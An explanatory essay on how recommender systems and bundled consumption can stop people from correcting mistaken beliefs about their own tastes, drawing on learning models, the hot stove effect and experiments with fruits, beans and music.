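# How recommender systems can keep people from learning their own tastes

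## How people misjudge their own tastes and what a recommender adds

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person sees next from a catalogue too large to look through. Video feeds, music services, online shops and news sites all use one. People are often still learning their own tastes, largely by trying things, and if software selects most of what they try, it also selects the evidence they learn from. A listener who wrongly thinks she dislikes folk music might hear a song that changes her mind, or she might never hear folk again. Much of the research on these systems treats a person's tastes as settled and focuses on how well the software can identify them.

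The problem arises with what economists call experience goods, which people can evaluate only by trying them. A shopper can judge a desk by looking at it and measuring it, but she can only guess whether she will like a film, a restaurant or a holiday until she has tried it.

These guesses can be inaccurate even for familiar things. In *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020) asked 73 adults to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much they would enjoy their meals over the next two weeks. The participants then rated each meal on a smartphone right after eating it. Across 2,898 meals and snacks, the group's average forecast of 79.9 was close to the average rating of 80.8, but individual forecasts were much less accurate. Forty-three people expected too little and thirty too much, and the typical gap between a forecast and a meal's rating was about 16 points. Some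 of that gap is ordinary variation between meals, which no single forecast could match. But each person rated about 40 meals, enough for the good and bad ones largely to cancel, and people's average errors still had a standard deviation of nearly 17 points. Some people may use the scale differently before and after eating. The question was also about meals in general, so the result doesn't show that anyone would order the wrong dish.

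Film viewers seem to know their tastes better. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found that their expectations were an unbiased guide to how they rated films after watching, though less accurate where they felt less certain. That is compatible with the eating study, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average and still mislead individual viewers about what to watch next.

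### Tastes, beliefs and surprises

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) presents a model of this kind of learning simple enough to work through by hand. A person's true preferences, β, are how much she actually enjoys each good or feature. Her estimated preferences, β̂, are how much she currently believes she enjoys them. The estimation error is β̂ − β, which is positive for a good she overvalues and negative for one she undervalues. She misperceives a preference when this error is not zero.

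Goods that she experiences together and judges by one overall enjoyment form a bundle. The songs on a playlist are a bundle, and so are the actors in a film. Her exposure is the whole sequence of goods she actually consumes, whoever chose them. The enjoyment u that she gets from a bundle is

u = x·β + ε

Here x lists how much of each good the bundle contains, and the dot means "multiply each amount by the true enjoyment per unit, then add up". The last term, ε, is noise, such as a bad mood or a poor pair of headphones. It averages zero, and its variance, σ², measures how widely it scatters. (The original equation also has a constant baseline, which the person knows and which makes no difference to the argument.)

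Take a listener with two genres to choose from, and measure enjoyment in points per track:

| | True preference (β) | Estimated preference (β̂) | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Folk | 7 | 4 | −3 |

A playlist of two jazz tracks and one folk track has x = (2, 1). It is worth 2 × 5 + 1 × 7 = 17 points to her, and she expects 2 × 6 + 1 × 4 = 16. Her surprise is the enjoyment she experiences minus the enjoyment she expected, which here is +1 on average. A folk track alone would bring an average surprise of +3. Beliefs in the model change only in response to surprise, so the playlist gives her much less reason to revise hers than the single track does, although both contain the same amount of folk.

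The equation is a simplification. It adds enjoyments together, so a jazz track can't make the folk track after it sound better, though an extension by Della Lena and colleagues allows for this. It also holds β fixed.

### Why trying things usually works

Suppose the listener tries one good by itself t times and estimates her taste for it by averaging her enjoyment. Each trial gives her β plus noise. If the noise is independent across trials, the expected squared error of her estimate is σ²/t. With σ at 2 points, her typical error is 2 points after one trial, 1 point after four and half a point after sixteen. She can keep this average without remembering every trial by moving her estimate, after trial t, 1/t of the way toward her enjoyment on that trial.

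The calculation overstates how quickly she learns, because it gives her starting opinion no weight after the first trial, and people tend to hold on to opinions. If she gives her old opinion the weight of k trials, the original mistake still fades, but more slowly, with a fraction k/(k + t) of it remaining on average after t trials. With k = 4, her estimate for folk rises from 4 to 5.5 after four tracks and to 6.7 after thirty-six.

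Real learning seems to work in roughly this way. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) reviews research in which people and other animals revise how much they value an option based on the difference between the reward they got and the reward they expected. Activity in dopamine neurons tracks that difference.

All this assumes that the listener keeps trying the good, but left to herself she may not. She rates jazz at 6 and folk at 4, so she plays jazz. Playing it corrects her mistake about jazz, and her estimate settles near 5. But 5 is still more than 4, so she keeps playing jazz and never finds out that folk would give her 2 more points a track. People tend to choose the goods they overvalue and learn from the disappointment, but they avoid the goods they undervalue, so those mistakes last. A recommender can therefore matter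 even if it creates no mistakes, because it can either leave this one in place or help correct it by playing her some folk.

### How a recommender learns

The software has to estimate the listener's tastes too. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) describe the standard approach in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*. The system represents each item as a list of attributes and each user as a list of affinities for those attributes. To predict a rating, it multiplies each attribute by the matching affinity and adds the results, as in the equation for enjoyment. It fits the affinities to the user's past ratings or to behaviour such as watch time. If nobody has measured the attributes, it can estimate both lists at once from the ratings of many users. A recommender may therefore have information about a person's tastes that she lacks, because it can use data from people who resemble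 her and have already tried what she avoids.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a Chinese short-video platform whose system summarises each user's past engagement as a long list of numbers. The system uses this list to predict how long she would watch a given video and whether she would like or share it. It then weights those predictions according to the platform's business goals and sends her the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the code that the social network X released in January 2026 ranks posts similarly, by the engagement it predicts from a user's likes, replies and shares.

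What she does with those videos becomes data for the next round of predictions. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, divides this feedback loop into collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the results back to users, which affects their later behaviour. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) emphasised early on that each model therefore trains on data that an earlier model's recommendations had already shaped. The user's β̂ likewise rests on a history that the software partly selected, and it in turn influences what she clicks.

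### What correction requires

A person's mistaken belief about her own tastes fades only if she tries the item and can trace her enjoyment to it. She and the software also have to interpret her reaction accurately. A feedback loop can interfere with each of these conditions.

A recommender can stop a listener from trying more of a genre. The error σ²/t shrinks only as the number of trials, t, grows. If she skips two folk tracks and the system responds by dropping folk from her feed, t stops growing. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, a consumer never learns the true value of a good that is missing from every later bundle, however much else they consume. The system can also deprive itself of data this way. Luo and colleagues describe a system that underrates a user's interest in a category, rarely shows it, and so collects too little evidence to revise its estimate.

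Bundling makes it hard to tell how much each good contributes to enjoyment. Suppose the listener hears folk only on the playlist with two jazz tracks and one folk track. With enough repetition she learns that the playlist is worth 17 points. That total fits her true values of 5 per jazz track and 7 per folk track, but it fits 6 for jazz and 5 for folk equally well, which puts the genres in the wrong order. She can't find out which values are right by playing the same playlist more. How she divides a surprise among the goods in a bundle depends on what she has consumed together before, and the rule for this needs its own section.

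A recommender can also misread users' reactions. A click comes before the experience, so it mostly reflects what the user expects to enjoy, β̂, and a system that treats clicks as evidence of β will copy her mistakes. Behaviour during the experience can mislead as well. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of code that Twitter published before it became X, warns against optimising for how long people pause over a post, because people can pause over something without enjoying it, as drivers do when they slow down to look at a crash.

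A recommender can also give a listener evidence about her tastes that she lacks. It can play her a folk track on its own because similar listeners turned out to like folk, then ask her to rate it. The feedback loop alone doesn't determine whether the recommender helps her learn her tastes or keeps her from learning them.

### Mistaken tastes and changing tastes

So far β has been fixed and only β̂ has changed. In other models, exposure changes the taste itself. In the one that Dean and Morgenstern study, a user's preferences shift towards an item she consumes and likes, and away from one she consumes and dislikes, in proportion to how strongly she feels. Affinity runs from −1 to 1. If it starts at 0.5 and the model's step size is also 0.5, one exposure raises it to about 0.65 and a second to about 0.79. With enough repeats it approaches 1, while a user who starts at −0.5 drifts towards −1.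 In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2022) let the chance that a user picks an item depend on the mix of her past choices. This can produce a "rabbit hole", in which she becomes more likely to continue the further in she goes. In both models, a user who comes to like something more does so because she has had more of it, not because she has made an error.

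Discovering a taste and acquiring one can look the same from outside, since in both cases the person ends up choosing more folk. If she already had the taste and had misjudged it, her enjoyment stays level on average while her expectations rise to match it. If her taste is changing, her enjoyment itself changes. Telling the two apart therefore takes a record of what she expected and what she then felt, and behavioural logs contain neither. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) similarly points out that when a system that keeps retraining gets better at predicting people, it is hard to tell whether its model of them has improved, their tastes have changed on their own, or it has trained them into habits that suit its objective.

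People can also be wrong about how their tastes will change. *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* summarises early experiments with ice cream, yogurt and short pieces of music. Participants mostly predicted that they would come to like these things less, but they often came to like them more or dislike them less. Tastes that grow with familiarity come up again later, but β is fixed unless stated otherwise.

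The recommender's estimate of the user can also be wrong when she knows what she likes. Luo and colleagues interpret a field experiment from spring 2022 this way. The platform had celebrities record short videos telling people to go to sleep, and between 1 and 5 a.m. it ranked those videos higher for a random tenth of its users until each had seen one. Among the treated users, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign, and some of the increase lasted for weeks afterward. Luo and colleagues suggest that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that it revised its estimate when they responded to the videos. The lasting increase suggests that something other than the reminder videos was keeping people on the platform. But the usage data do not include what viewers had expected to enjoy, so some of them may have learned only during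 the campaign that they liked celebrity clips.

### Exploration

Luo and colleagues call the campaign "forced exploration". Exploration is choosing something partly to learn from it, while expecting to enjoy it less right now than another option. Morishita and Suzuki illustrate it with someone who has moved to a new city and found a restaurant she likes. She can keep going back or risk a worse meal in the hope of finding somewhere better. People explore in at least two ways. Sometimes they pick an option they rate lower more or less at random, and sometimes they deliberately choose the options they are least sure about.

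The listener who has settled on jazz expects to enjoy a folk track 1 point less, since she rates jazz at 5 and folk at 4. If she gives her old opinion of folk the weight of four trials, two folk tracks will on average raise her estimate to the level of jazz, and a third will raise it above. From then on, she gains 2 points per track by choosing folk over jazz. She expects to lose by exploring only because she underestimates folk, and she can't know that beforehand.

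Platforms also explore, but often to learn about new items rather than users' tastes. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest shows users new posts that don't yet have a record of engagement. To measure the value of this, the company kept some users on a catalogue without new posts. It found that exploration reduced engagement somewhat in the short term, but made up for this by retaining more users. Exploration of this kind teaches the system which new posts are good. A user could see hundreds of new posts in genres she already favours and learn nothing about the genres she avoids.

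## Experiments on whether trying things corrects mistaken tastes

The listener who plays only jazz is an invented example. It is hard to find out whether real people get stuck in the same way, because nobody can look up a person's true preferences and compare them with her choices. Some experimenters avoid this problem by making up the goods and deciding what each is worth to the person choosing.

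### Fruit with hidden values

*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) describes an online game that 646 people played for money. In each round a player could buy three units of food, or six in some versions. Bread was always available and gave her 65 points a unit. Ten fictional fruits were each available in either a quarter or half of the rounds. Every fruit had a fixed true value between 50 and 80 points, but at first the player saw only a guess, which the experimenters made by adding a random error to the true value. Once she bought a unit of the fruit, the software replaced the guess with the true value for the rest of the game, which lasted 10 or 20 rounds. The true value corresponds to β and the number on her screen to β̂.

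Players learned a fruit's exact value from a single unit. Their main obstacle was that buying an untried fruit meant giving up something else they could have bought. In the 2018 version of *Preference Discovery*, the same three economists work out what a perfectly rational shopper would do. Suppose bread is worth 65 points and her guess for a fruit is 60, with the fruit equally likely to be worth 50 or 70. If she tries one unit instead of bread, she loses 5 points on average. Half the time she discovers the fruit is worth 70 and gains 5 points on every later unit, and otherwise she goes back to bread. Her expected gain is 2.5 points per later unit, so the trial is worthwhile if she expects more than two later chances to buy. If her guess is instead 58 and the fruit is equally likely to be worth 50 or 66, she loses 7 points on average by trying it and gains an expected half point per later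 unit, so she would need more than fourteen later chances.

Even a rational shopper therefore leaves some goods untried, especially if they are rare or she is impatient. Her choices then become stable, and to an observer she looks like someone who knows her tastes.

By round 20, the average player had tried about 87% of the goods, and half of the players had tried them all, compared with only 16% in the shorter game. At any given point, players were about 11 percentage points more likely to know a fruit's value if it appeared in half of the rounds rather than a quarter. But in the longer game, three quarters of players bought nothing new in the last five rounds.

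The starting guesses were right on average, but by the end of the longer game players' estimates were 2 points too low on average, and their estimates for fruits they had never tried were 15 points too low. This happened because players bought fruits whose guesses were too high and saw the true values, while many of the guesses that were too low went uncorrected, not because players lowered their opinion of fruits they hadn't tried.

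To measure how much players lost, Delaney and colleagues compared each player's points in a round with the most she could have earned from the goods on offer. In the final round, players earned 90.7% of the maximum in the shorter game and 95.4% in the longer one. The game's settings imply that a player who bought only bread would have earned about 89% on average, so fruit could add only about 11 percentage points. After 20 rounds, players in the longer game were still missing 4.6% of the maximum, or about two fifths of the possible gain from fruit.

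Some of this loss had nothing to do with mistaken tastes. In 21% of choices, players bought a good they already knew was worth less than another on offer. In about 6% of rounds they earned nothing, which happened if they let the one-minute clock run out. The share of players who got stuck is a more direct measure of mistaken tastes. At the end of the longer game, 33% had tried every fruit that looked better than bread but had missed at least one that really was better. Some of them might still have gambled on a less promising fruit. The share falls to 12% if we count only players who had also tried every fruit that could conceivably have repaid a gamble.

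### The hot stove effect

Every fruit in the game showed its true value at the first bite. With real goods the first trial can mislead, as when a listener hears a good folk band on a bad night. She may then stop listening to the band and never get the evidence that would correct her. If the band had played unusually well, she would have come back, and the later performances would have corrected her impression. Denrell and March (2001) named this pattern the "hot stove effect" in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too.

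Suppose a safe option is always worth 0.5, and a better but variable option is worth 0.6 on average. A person tries the better option once, gets 0.2, and takes that as her estimate. Since 0.2 is less than 0.5, she returns to the safe option and never corrects her estimate. She gets 0.1 less on average from every later choice, and nothing unexpected happens that would let her notice. Someone who got 1.0 on the first trial would overestimate the option by the same amount that she underestimates it. The table shows how both estimates would change if each person averaged all her trials and every later trial gave exactly 0.6.

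| Further trials | Estimate after a first trial of 0.2 | Estimate after a first trial of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Only the lucky person will choose to make these further trials. If half of a large group estimates 0.2 after the first trial and the other half estimates 1.0, the average is 0.6, which is correct. The average then falls toward 0.4, because the lucky half keeps learning and its estimates fall toward 0.6, while the other half stays at 0.2.

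The effect occurs even when people only cut back on an option rather than avoid it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example. An option is worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone tries it twice. Those whose average is positive try it ten more times, and those whose average is negative try it once more. The final estimates average −0.14, and about 59% of people end up below zero. This happens because an early average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 after ten more trials, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one more. By the same logic, a recommender that responds to two skips by playing less folk, rather than none, still biases the listener's estimate downward until she has heard enough.

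People can also end up with mistaken beliefs when their reasoning is sound. Denrell considers people who follow the rules of probability and give small samples little weight. Their beliefs are right on average across the group. But if they sample more after a good start, most of them still end up with a belief below that average, while a smaller number end up above it by a larger margin.

Denrell's *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) applies the argument to impressions of other people. Bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people avoid those they dislike. But a bad impression is more likely to change if the two people meet often anyway, for example because they share an office. In theory, then, exposure that doesn't depend on liking can correct a mistaken bad impression.

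### Learning about the beans one refuses

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, tested a similar question with a computer game about beans. The beans differed in shape and number of speckles, and each either added 10 units to a student's score or took 10 away. Students accepted or refused each bean as it appeared, and learned its value only if they accepted it. In the first experiment, 88 students saw each of 36 beans three times. Afterward, they correctly identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones.

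Fazio and colleagues ran a second experiment with 208 students to test whether the gap arose because bad outcomes are easier to remember. They showed half the students the value of every bean, including the ones they refused. If memory were the cause, the gap should have appeared in both groups, but it disappeared in the group that saw every value. Across both groups, students got 73% of the bad beans and 68% of the good ones right, which implies a gap of roughly ten percentage points among those who learned only from the beans they accepted. The extra feedback didn't make students noticeably more accurate overall, but it stopped them from misjudging good beans more often than bad ones.

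Fazio and colleagues describe a companion simulation that showed the same asymmetry. A small neural network learned to sort the beans. With feedback on every bean, it made no errors. When it could learn only from beans it had "eaten", it still recognised nearly all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones.

Mistakes that people pick up from others can last in the same way. In a further experiment, 75 students read a note, supposedly from an earlier player, about round beans with few speckles. Some notes praised these beans and some warned against them, and either kind could be false. By their fourth encounter with the beans, students who had read false praise refused them as often as students who had read a true warning. But most students who had read a false warning kept refusing good beans through all fifteen encounters.

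Students tried more beans when they had less to lose. They accepted 73% of the beans when good ones gave 10 points and bad ones took away 2, against 63% when good ones gave 2 and bad ones took away 10. The group that accepted more also showed a smaller gap between what it learned about good beans and bad ones. But even students who got full feedback tended to call an unfamiliar bean bad when it was equally similar to good and bad ones they knew. Similarly, a listener who comes to like one folk singer may still doubt that they will like the next.

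The comparison with tastes is limited because a screen can display a bean's value, but a listener has to hear a song she skipped to learn how much she would enjoy it.

### Weeks of unfamiliar music

In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) gave people music they hadn't chosen. The 110 participants lived in Italy, Spain and Portugal, listened to music for more than an hour a day and knew little electronic music. During the middle four weeks of the twelve-week study, they listened to a three-minute mix of electronic tracks every weekday. They received no recommendations in the four weeks before or the four weeks after. One randomly chosen group heard mixes spanning twenty genres of electronic music, and the other heard only trance.

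Participants rated each mix after hearing it. At the start and end of the study, and weekly during the listening period, they also said how often they would be open to an hour of electronic music, from never to every day. A timed word-sorting test measured whether they associated the genre with pleasant or unpleasant words. Porcaro and colleagues report that diverse recommendations increased participants' openness to electronic music, made them curious about it, and may weaken both positive and negative associations with it. The last questionnaire came four weeks after the last mix, and the researchers conclude that some levels of diversity may have long-term effects on attitudes.

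Everyone in the study heard electronic music, so the random assignment tests the effect of more variety, not of exposure itself. Without a group that heard none, the weakened associations are hard to interpret, because extreme scores tend to move toward the middle on a second test even if nothing has changed. The researchers also paid participants to hear each mix to the end, whereas users of a music service can skip it.

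It is hard to tell whether these listeners corrected a belief or acquired a taste. The ratings record how much they enjoyed each mix, but openness to an hour of listening is only a rough measure of how much they expected to enjoy it. The trance group offers the better test because its music stayed much the same. If those listeners grew more open while their ratings held steady, that would suggest they were correcting a belief, whereas rising ratings would suggest their taste was changing. In the other group the genre kept changing, so a higher rating might only mean that listeners preferred that day's genre. Each rating also covers a whole mix, so it doesn't show which tracks they enjoyed.

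*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues, 2025) summarises a longitudinal study by Liang and Willemsen in which listeners chose an unfamiliar genre to explore. The listeners considered the system more helpful when they could adjust how closely its recommendations followed their existing tastes. Their judgements of the system can't show whether they had corrected a belief or changed their tastes.

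Nonnemaker and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which 21 people completed, some of them employees of a music-video platform. Each participant chose a genre to explore and heard six sets of 20 songs within two weeks. Six participants got songs from the new genre straight away. The other fifteen started near their favourites and moved toward the new genre step by step. Those who took small steps liked 34% of the songs they heard from the new genre, against 12% for those who jumped straight in. They also rated the genre higher at the end, at 4.9 on a seven-point scale against 1.9. The people who jumped straight in had rated it higher at the start, but their opinion quickly fell. For seven of the fifteen, the system also adapted the steps to the songs they liked, but this made no statistically clear difference.

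These groups are very small, and nine of the 30 people who began the experiment didn't finish. The researchers took no measurements after the last set of songs, so they couldn't tell whether any changes lasted. The groups also heard different songs, so there are several possible explanations for the results. People who took the gradual route may have reached a part of the genre they would have liked all along, or they may have learned to like it by hearing the songs along the way. Those who jumped in may have correctly learned that they didn't like typical songs in the genre. The researchers could have separated these possibilities better if everyone had predicted and then rated the same few songs at the beginning and again at the end.

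### What a recommender would have to do differently

To correct a listener's mistake about folk, a recommender has to keep playing her folk even when she wouldn't choose it. In the hot stove example, a single typical experience raises the unlucky person's estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, which is still below the safe option's 0.5. If the recommender lets her choose at that point, she will return to the safe option, and the system may treat this as evidence that she was right to avoid the other one. She needs four typical experiences in total before she rates the better option higher.

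Persistence reduces her enjoyment when the dislike is justified. If the option really is worth 0.2, four more trials reduce her total enjoyment by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If it is worth 0.6, she gains 0.1 on each of the four trials and on every later choice. If the two cases are equally likely, the policy breaks even when a person whose dislike was mistaken chooses the better option twelve times, including the four trials. If only one dislike in four is mistaken, she has to choose it thirty-six times. A recommender that can identify which dislikes are likely to be mistaken will therefore do much better than one that experiments on all of them.

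The number of trials a listener gets shouldn't depend on how the first ones go, because the bias that Denrell describes doesn't arise if people fix the number in advance. A music service could decide to play her five folk tracks over a month and play them all even if she dislikes the first two. It could make the trials less unpleasant by spreading them among songs she already enjoys, or by starting with folk that resembles her favourites. Songs picked to suit her would lead her to overestimate how much she likes folk in general. That does little harm while the service keeps picking them, but it could mislead her when she chooses folk for herself.

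A listener who still prefers jazz after five folk tracks may have learned as much about her tastes as one who switches, so the service can't measure its success by how much folk she plays afterwards. Before each track, it would have to ask how much she expects to enjoy it, then ask afterwards how much she did, and check whether the difference between the two ratings shrinks over time.

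## How goods consumed together can hide a mistaken taste

Spreading folk tracks among songs a listener already enjoys makes them easier to sit through, but it can also stop her from learning from them. A listener who overvalues jazz by 1 point a track and undervalues folk by 3 might expect a playlist of three jazz tracks and one folk track to give her 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 points. On average it gives her 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. If she judges only the playlist as a whole, it matches her prediction, so she has no reason to change her mind about either genre. Even after playing it every day for a year, she could still pick jazz whenever she chose for herself.

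Most other mixes would surprise her, and she would then have to work out which genre caused the surprise. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, she does this as a statistician would, by finding the values that best fit everything she has consumed so far. What she learns from a playlist therefore depends on both its contents and what she has heard before.

### How she divides a surprise

Suppose another listener truly enjoys folk and jazz equally, at 1 point a track. She has heard one folk track alone, one jazz track alone, and one playlist with a track of each. Because of noise, she got 0.9, 1.2 and 2.1 points from them. Values of 0.9 for folk and 1.2 for jazz fit all three experiences exactly, so those are her estimates. She undervalues folk by 0.1 and overvalues jazz by 0.2. Below, (2, 1) means a playlist of two folk tracks and one jazz track, with the folk count always first.

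The co-occurrence matrix, Z, summarises her history. She has heard folk twice, jazz twice, and the two together once:

| Z | Folk | Jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Folk | 2 | 1 |
| Jazz | 1 | 2 |

When a playlist contains several tracks of a genre, it adds to each entry the product of the two genres' track counts. The playlist (2, 1), with two folk tracks and one jazz track, would add 4 to the folk–folk entry, 2 to each folk–jazz entry and 1 to the jazz–jazz entry.

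The rule for dividing a surprise uses W, the inverse of Z:

| W | Folk | Jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Folk | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Jazz | −1/3 | 2/3 |

W describes the uncertainty her history leaves in her two estimates. Multiplied by the noise variance σ², its diagonal entries are the variances of the estimates, and its off-diagonal entries are the covariance between them. The covariance is negative here because she learned about the sum of the two values from the shared playlist, but nothing about how that sum divides between jazz and folk. If she has overestimated the value of jazz, she has probably underestimated the value of folk.

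When she hears a new playlist x, her estimates change as follows:

new estimates = old estimates + Wx / (1 + x·Wx) × surprise

The rule follows from the definition of the best fit. For each genre, multiply the amount on each playlist by the enjoyment that playlist gave, and add up the results over her whole history. Call the list of totals s. The best-fitting (least-squares) estimates are the ones that satisfy Zβ̂ = s. A new playlist with enjoyment u changes Z to Z + xx′, where xx′ is the table of products described above, and it adds xu to s. Her enjoyment u equals what she expected, x·β̂, plus the surprise. Her new estimates therefore have to satisfy

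(Z + xx′) × new estimates = Zβ̂ + x(x·β̂ + surprise) = (Z + xx′)β̂ + x × surprise

So the change in her estimates, multiplied by Z + xx′, must equal x × surprise. The formula satisfies this condition because (Z + xx′)Wx = x + x(x·Wx) = x(1 + x·Wx), and dividing by 1 + x·Wx leaves x.

The top of the fraction, Wx, determines how she splits the surprise between the genres, and the bottom determines how much she revises her estimates in response. The term x·Wx measures how unsure she was about the playlist, compared with the noise in a single experience. She attributes most of the surprise to her own mistakes if she was very unsure, and to chance if she was confident. With a single good that she has already tried t − 1 times, W is 1/(t − 1) and the fraction is 1/t, which is the averaging rule for goods tried alone.

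Suppose she now hears one jazz track by itself, so x = (0, 1). Then Wx is (−1/3, 2/3) and x·Wx is 2/3. Dividing Wx by 1 + 2/3 gives −0.2 for folk and 0.4 for jazz. She expected 1.2 points and on average gets 1, a surprise of −0.2. Multiplying the two values by this surprise raises her estimate for folk by 0.04 to 0.94 and lowers her estimate for jazz by 0.08 to 1.12. The table shows how four playlists would change her starting estimates of 0.90 for folk and 1.20 for jazz, on average.

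| Playlist (folk, jazz) | Expected enjoyment | Average enjoyment | New folk estimate | New jazz estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.18 |
| (2, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| (1, 1) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.18 |

### Changing her mind about music she did not hear

The jazz track raised her opinion of folk, although she heard no folk. She remembers that a playlist of both genres gave her 2.1 points, so if jazz contributed less than she thought, folk must have contributed more.

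A surprise about one good can change the consumer's estimates of goods she has never had with it. In an example from Della Lena and colleagues, she has tried each of four goods once alone, and has also tried good 1 with good 2, good 2 with good 3, and good 3 with good 4. She then tries good 1 alone again and enjoys it 1 point more than she expected. The rule raises her estimate for good 1 by 13/34, or about 0.38, lowers good 2 by 0.15, raises good 3 by 0.06 and lowers good 4 by 0.03. If good 1 is better than she thought, good 2 deserves less credit for the time she had them together. That leaves more credit for good 3 in its pairing with good 2, and so less for good 4 in its pairing with good 3. If no chain of shared experiences connected two goods, a surprise about one would not change her estimate of the other.

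Della Lena and colleagues illustrated the rule on a larger scale by applying it to 680 films and the 121 actors who appeared in them most often. They treated each film as a bundle of actors and its box-office earnings as the enjoyment of a single representative viewer. When Cate Blanchett appeared in *Thor: Ragnarok* in 2017, the estimates for Robert Downey Jr. and Leonardo DiCaprio fell and the one for Samuel L. Jackson rose, although the data didn't list any of the three as actors in that film. The exercise doesn't test the rule, because the calculation would produce such changes whether or not any real viewer thought this way.

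Revising an opinion of an absent good doesn't always make it more accurate. The listener's opinion of folk improves because her two errors have opposite signs. If she had overvalued folk as well, at 1.1, the disappointing jazz track would have raised her estimate to 1.14, making it less accurate. Her combined error would still have shrunk, because her estimate of jazz would have moved much closer to its true value.

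### Playlists that teach her nothing

The playlist (2, 1) is a zero-surprise bundle. Her two folk tracks are worth 0.2 more than she thinks and her jazz track 0.2 less, so she expects 3 points and gets 3. Proposition 3 of Della Lena and colleagues gives the general condition for two goods. Call the overvalued good i, with estimation error eᵢ above zero, and the undervalued good j, with error eⱼ below zero. A bundle with positive amounts xᵢ and xⱼ brings an average surprise of −(xᵢeᵢ + xⱼeⱼ). This is zero when

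xⱼ / xᵢ = −eᵢ / eⱼ

For this listener the right-hand side is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, so any playlist with twice as much folk as jazz will hide the errors. The listener at the start of this section has errors of +1 for jazz and −3 for folk, so a playlist will hide hers if it has a third as much folk as jazz.

A zero-surprise bundle leaves her estimates unchanged on average but makes her more confident in them, including her estimate for folk, which is still wrong. Each playlist adds to Z whether or not it surprises her, and as Z grows, W shrinks. After she hears (2, 1) once, the folk–folk entry of W drops from 2/3 to 1/3. A folk track on its own would then raise her estimate for folk to only 0.925, compared with 0.94 if she had never heard the playlist. After ten such playlists, the same track would raise her estimate to only about 0.916.

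However, her uncertainty about jazz stays the same because of the particular mix and her history. Even after ten playlists, hearing a jazz track alone would move her estimates to 0.94 and 1.12. So if she reasons as the model assumes, the best way to correct her opinion of folk would be to let her hear jazz by itself.

### Playlists that make a mistake worse

A playlist with one track of each genre gives her 2 points. She expected 2.1, because she overvalues jazz by more than she undervalues folk, but she can't tell which genre caused the shortfall. For x = (1, 1), Wx is (1/3, 1/3) and x·Wx is 2/3, so she moves each estimate by 0.2 times the surprise. Both fall by 0.02, folk to 0.88 and jazz to 1.18. Her estimate for jazz is now more accurate, but she undervalues folk slightly more than before.

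If she keeps hearing the same playlist and there is no further noise, her estimates settle at 0.85 and 1.15. These add up to 2, which is what the playlist is worth, so it no longer surprises her. The gap between them is still 0.3, as it was at the start. Her errors are slightly smaller overall, but her choice of a single track depends only on the gap, so she will still pick jazz.

The second part of Proposition 3 says when a pleasant surprise raises both estimates, including the one that was already too high. The bundle must contain more of the undervalued good than the zero-surprise mix does, so that it turns out better than expected. In addition, one of two conditions has to hold. Either wᵢⱼ, the entry of W that links the two goods, is positive, or the bundle is balanced enough that

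|wᵢⱼ| / wⱼⱼ < xⱼ / xᵢ < wᵢᵢ / |wᵢⱼ|

If one good dominates the bundle, she can tell where the surprise came from and corrects her estimate of that good. In a balanced bundle she can't, so she moves both estimates in the same direction, lowering both after an unpleasant surprise.

With this listener's history, a playlist is "balanced" if it has between half and twice as many folk tracks as jazz tracks. Balanced playlists are the danger for her, because they all disappoint her and lower both of her estimates. No playlist can raise both, because she is pleasantly surprised only when there is more than twice as much folk as jazz. If she had started with folk at 0.8 instead, with the same history, three folk tracks and two jazz tracks would have given her 5 points when she expected 4.8. Her estimate for folk would have risen to about 0.85, and her estimate for jazz would have risen from 1.2 to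 about 1.21, although it was already too high.

The other condition, a positive wᵢⱼ, needs at least three goods if she can only consume positive amounts. With two goods, consuming them together always makes the entry negative. In the four-good chain, goods 1 and 3 have a positive entry because each has shared a bundle with good 2, so if good 2 turns out worse than expected, her estimates of both rise. A surprise from a bundle of goods 1 and 3 will then move both estimates the same way, whatever the proportions.

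### How hard it is to hide a mistake

Nobody can build a zero-surprise playlist for a listener who undervalues both genres or overvalues both, because every mix will turn out better than she expects in the first case and worse in the second. Two mistakes can offset each other only if they run in opposite directions, unless the goods are features that a designer can reduce below some standard amount, as when a phone maker makes the screen larger and the battery smaller.

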